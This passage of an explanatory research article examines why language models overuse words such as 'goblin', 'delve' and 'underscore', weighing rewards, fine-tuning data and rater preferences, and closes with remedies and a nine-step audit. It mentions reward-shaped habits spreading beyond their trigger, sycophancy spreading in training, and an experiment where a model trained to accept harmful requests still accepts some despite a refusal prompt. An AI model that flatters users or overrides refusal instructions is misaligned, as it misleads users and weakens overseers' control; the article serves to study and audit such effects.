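The playful-mentor result may be consistent with OpenAI's explanation, even though Nerdy was a distinctive persona too, because Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in percentage points and OpenAI measured proportional growth. If goblins tripled from 1% to 3% of responses under Nerdy and from 0.013% to 0.039% elsewhere, the habit would have spread fully in proportional terms but barely in percentage points. The small rate elsewhere would still produce a substantial share of the goblins, because 97.5% of responses came from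 outside Nerdy.

Earlier training can also make a habit spread more widely. After Qwen3-4B had learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, further goblin training under other prompts left a gap of 4.8 points instead of 63.5. Some of that effect could be left over from the first stage, but the first stage also made sycophancy spread more widely, reducing its gap from 20.7 points to 7.4. If this also happens in larger models, a few mentions of goblins in ordinary training examples could make the effects of a later reward for one personality harder to contain.

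### Searching the training data

OpenAI searched the SFT examples for GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". This fits its account of a loop in which rewarded answers became training examples. Training on such examples could cause a model to keep using these words after the reward was gone.

The search found the words but did not establish how much they mattered, and OpenAI doesn't say how many examples there were or how many of them a model had written. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) shows why a count alone would not settle the question. When asked to pick any word, 105 language models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The base version of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B never gave that answer in 199 attempts, but after SFT "serendipity" was the most common answer, at 14%. Yet the word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples for OLMo models. Either a few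 examples had a large effect, or SFT brought out a preference the base model already had.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often afterward. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may still have been in use even though the Nerdy prompt was gone. The increase therefore doesn't show that the habit outlived its source.

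To separate the causes, OpenAI would need four versions of the same training run: one with both the reward and the goblin examples, one with only the reward, one with only the examples, and one with neither. If goblins persisted in the run with only the examples but disappeared in the run with neither, the examples were sustaining them.

There is little public evidence about later models. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed releases up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest ones. A September note from OpenAI on GPT-6 Sol and Luna uses selected examples to show improvements in stock phrasing but gives no overall rate. OpenAI does not seem to have published any goblin figures for the GPT-6 models, so we can't tell whether its changes to training worked.

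### Measuring overused words

Researchers outside AI companies rarely have access to rewards or training data, but they can count words in published text. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) extrapolates each word's expected frequency from the years before ChatGPT and subtracts it from the actual frequency. If a word was expected in 1% of abstracts but appears in 4%, chatbots helped write at least 3% of abstracts, provided that nothing else raised the word's use. The types of words that became more common help to check this condition. Earlier jumps in vocabulary mostly involved nouns tied to new subjects, whereas those in 2023 and 2024 involved stylistic verbs and adjectives.

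*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* adds a comparison with a chatbot's own writing. Juzek and Ward found about 7,300 words whose use in biomedical abstracts rose significantly between 2020 and 2024. They went through the largest increases and removed words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 without one. But a rise in use doesn't show that a word came from ChatGPT. "Mash", for example, became ten times as common, and ChatGPT is not known to overuse it. So they had GPT-3.5 rewrite 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and kept only the 21 words that it used significantly more than the human authors had.

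Neither method shows that the measure would have shown no change in an ordinary period. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) therefore also applies its measure to years before chatbots existed. An auditor can do the same with two model releases from before the suspected problem. If the measure finds an equally large "spread" between them, it is too sensitive.

### Did human raters cause it?

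If the training data caused the overuse, the words should be common in the kinds of text that models learn from. Juzek and Ward found that GPT-3.5 used the 21 words far more often than scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia did. The overuse is therefore unlikely to come from simple imitation of pretraining text, although OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-3.5 was trained on.

Another suggestion is that raters in countries such as Nigeria favoured words that are common in their own English. Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which the words were especially frequent. But most of the collections they searched contained only about a million words, so a word used five times per million would appear only about five times in each. They could easily have missed a real difference between dialects.

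In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the same 9,853 abstracts. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base version's text and 124.9 times in the text from the version trained to follow instructions. "Radar" also rose steeply, but only because a few abstracts were about radar and the trained version stayed on topic. Giving both versions the same prompts therefore doesn't remove every effect of topic on word counts.

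They then tested whether people prefer these words. Llama wrote many versions of 30 abstracts, and for each abstract, the researchers paired a version that had many of the overused words with one of similar length that had few. Participants in Africa and Southeast Asia, where many companies recruit raters, chose the version with more of the words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. In an earlier experiment, participants in India had shown no significant preference overall, and abstracts that began with "delve" had done worse.

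The 52.4% result is less certain than it looks. Juzek and Ward report it as highly significant, but their test treats all the ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts. That model implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

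Even a real preference of this size may be too small to explain the increases. Under the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, a win rate of 52.4% multiplies the odds of a rare pattern by 2.6 when β is 0.1. "Underscore" became 29 times as common, which would require a β of about 0.03. "Nuanced" fits the explanation even less well. It had the largest increase of any word, yet participants chose the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". Juzek and Ward suggest that participants may have learned to associate the word with chatbots. If so, their choices are weak evidence of what the raters who trained Llama preferred.

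SFT is another possible cause, because the trained Llama had also gone through it. Juzek and Ward set it aside because nobody had linked it to overused words, but Parikh's later results make it a stronger candidate. In three open model families with a saved version from each stage, SFT did more than any other stage to move one-word answers towards those that other models give. Preference training changed little, and in OLMo 3.1 32B it reduced the share of "serendipity" from 14% to 7%. One-word answers are not scientific prose, but the result shows that models can pick up a shared favourite before any preference training. As with sycophancy, ratings could still have influenced the models indirectly through the SFT examples.

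SFT and DPO also don't always produce such habits. *Not X, but When* (2026) measured how often 12 open models from different training stages used a Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction. Ten used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for human writers and between 2.4 and 8.7 for commercial models. Something specific to the commercial models' training, such as their examples or their raters, probably matters. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes a similar overused construction mainly to human feedback, but acknowledges that it infers this from the research on single words.

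It is also unclear whether the raters' choices reflect their background or the task. People who skim unfamiliar text for pay may take "intricate" as a sign of quality wherever they live. Juzek and Ward's second study had no comparison group from elsewhere. Showing the same pairs to raters in Lagos and London, with half of each group under time pressure, would separate the two effects.

### What each remedy can reach

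OpenAI's quickest remedies changed only the model's context. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which would have removed about two-thirds of all goblin mentions if Nerdy's former users then saw them as rarely as everyone else did. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

That instruction had no effect on ChatGPT. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) lists eight goblin phrases from one long conversation about a presentation, which took place after OpenAI had announced its fixes. One phrase referred back to "the same file-format goblin", which suggests that earlier mentions still in the context made later ones more likely. The conversation was published because it was funny, so it doesn't show how common this was.

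Instructions can also leave part of a trained habit in place. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests. It accepted all of them without a system prompt, and still accepted 26.2% with a prompt that told it to refuse.

A program can instead block the words as the model writes. *Antislop* (2025) describes one that backs up and tries again whenever a listed phrase appears. It suppresses every listed pattern but slows generation by 69% to 96%. *Antislop* also tests retraining aimed at the exact tokens where unwanted phrases begin, and finds this works better than DPO.

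For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered training examples that contained creature words. Removing the reward stops selection for the pattern, but a model that already mentions goblins won't mention them less unless the pattern is lost by chance in copying or reduced by a penalty, like the one for agreement. Filtering examples doesn't change the existing weights either, and a word list can't reliably separate the pattern from ordinary uses of the same words. OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter that deleted them all would have removed useful examples.

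Restarting from a version of the model without the habit removes it from the weights, but this takes the longest and works only if the reward and the examples are also fixed. Containing a habit during training takes less work. Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept the model's answers close to the original model's, but only when there was no system prompt. Goblins then appeared in 61.0% of Qwen3-4B's answers under the training prompt and 4.5% under other prompts. Without the penalty, the rates were 56.0% and 39.4%. Mixing the original model's answers into training worked about as well. Either method would suit a personality meant to stay optional, but neither has a published test on a habit that has already spread.

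| Remedy | What it acts on | How soon it works | What can bring the pattern back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire the personality | Context | At once | Users who write similar prompts; goblins in ordinary answers |
| Add an instruction | Context | At once | Any product or chat without the instruction |
| Block words during writing | Outputs, and so later context and data | At once, with slower answers | Substitutes that are not on the list |
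| Remove the reward | Selection in later training | Next training run | Existing weights; old examples; another reward for the same style |
| Filter the examples | Training data | Next training run | Existing weights; missed examples; the reward |
| Retrain from a clean version | Weights | When the new model is ready | The same reward or examples; a tendency of the base model |

### A reusable audit

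The procedure below assumes access to a model's training. An outsider can carry out the first four steps and part of the last.

1. Define the pattern before counting it, including plurals and close relatives. Add control words that should rise with the topic but not with the habit, such as "wizard" and "dragon" for goblins. Look for suspicious words in one set of answers and test them in another, because some of any thousand words will rise by chance.

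2. Give every model version the same prompts, with no system prompt, and record the share of answers that contain the pattern as well as its rate per 1,000 words. Longer answers have more room for any word. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of answers with 80% probability takes about 23,500 independent answers per version. Record dates as well as model names, since Wu and colleagues describe how Xiaomi replaced a model in September 2026 without changing its name.

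3. Have people who don't know which model wrote an answer judge whether the word was needed there. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting the share of answers with an unnecessary use separately from the share with any use. If only the second has risen, the topic has probably changed.

4. In real conversations, set aside those in which the user mentioned the word first. Compare the rest within topics, and apply the same measure to two releases from before the suspected change.

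5. Split the mentions by personality, product, language and system prompt, and divide by the number of answers in each group. Then run the suspicious prompt on an older version of the model to see what the prompt does by itself.

6. Score answers to the same task with and without the pattern under every reward used in training. Repeat the scoring after swapping only the word, and report the size of the difference along with the number of datasets.

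7. Measure the pattern in versions saved throughout training, both with and without the prompt that earns the reward. Search the examples used between the last version without the habit and the first one with it, and note which of them a model wrote.

8. Retrain a small model with the reward removed, with the examples removed, with both removed and with neither, using several random seeds for each. If that is too expensive, describe the cause as suspected.

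9. After the fix, repeat the count with any protective instruction switched off, and include likely substitutes for the banned words. Repeat it again on the next model, because a low rate behind an instruction shows only that the instruction is working.
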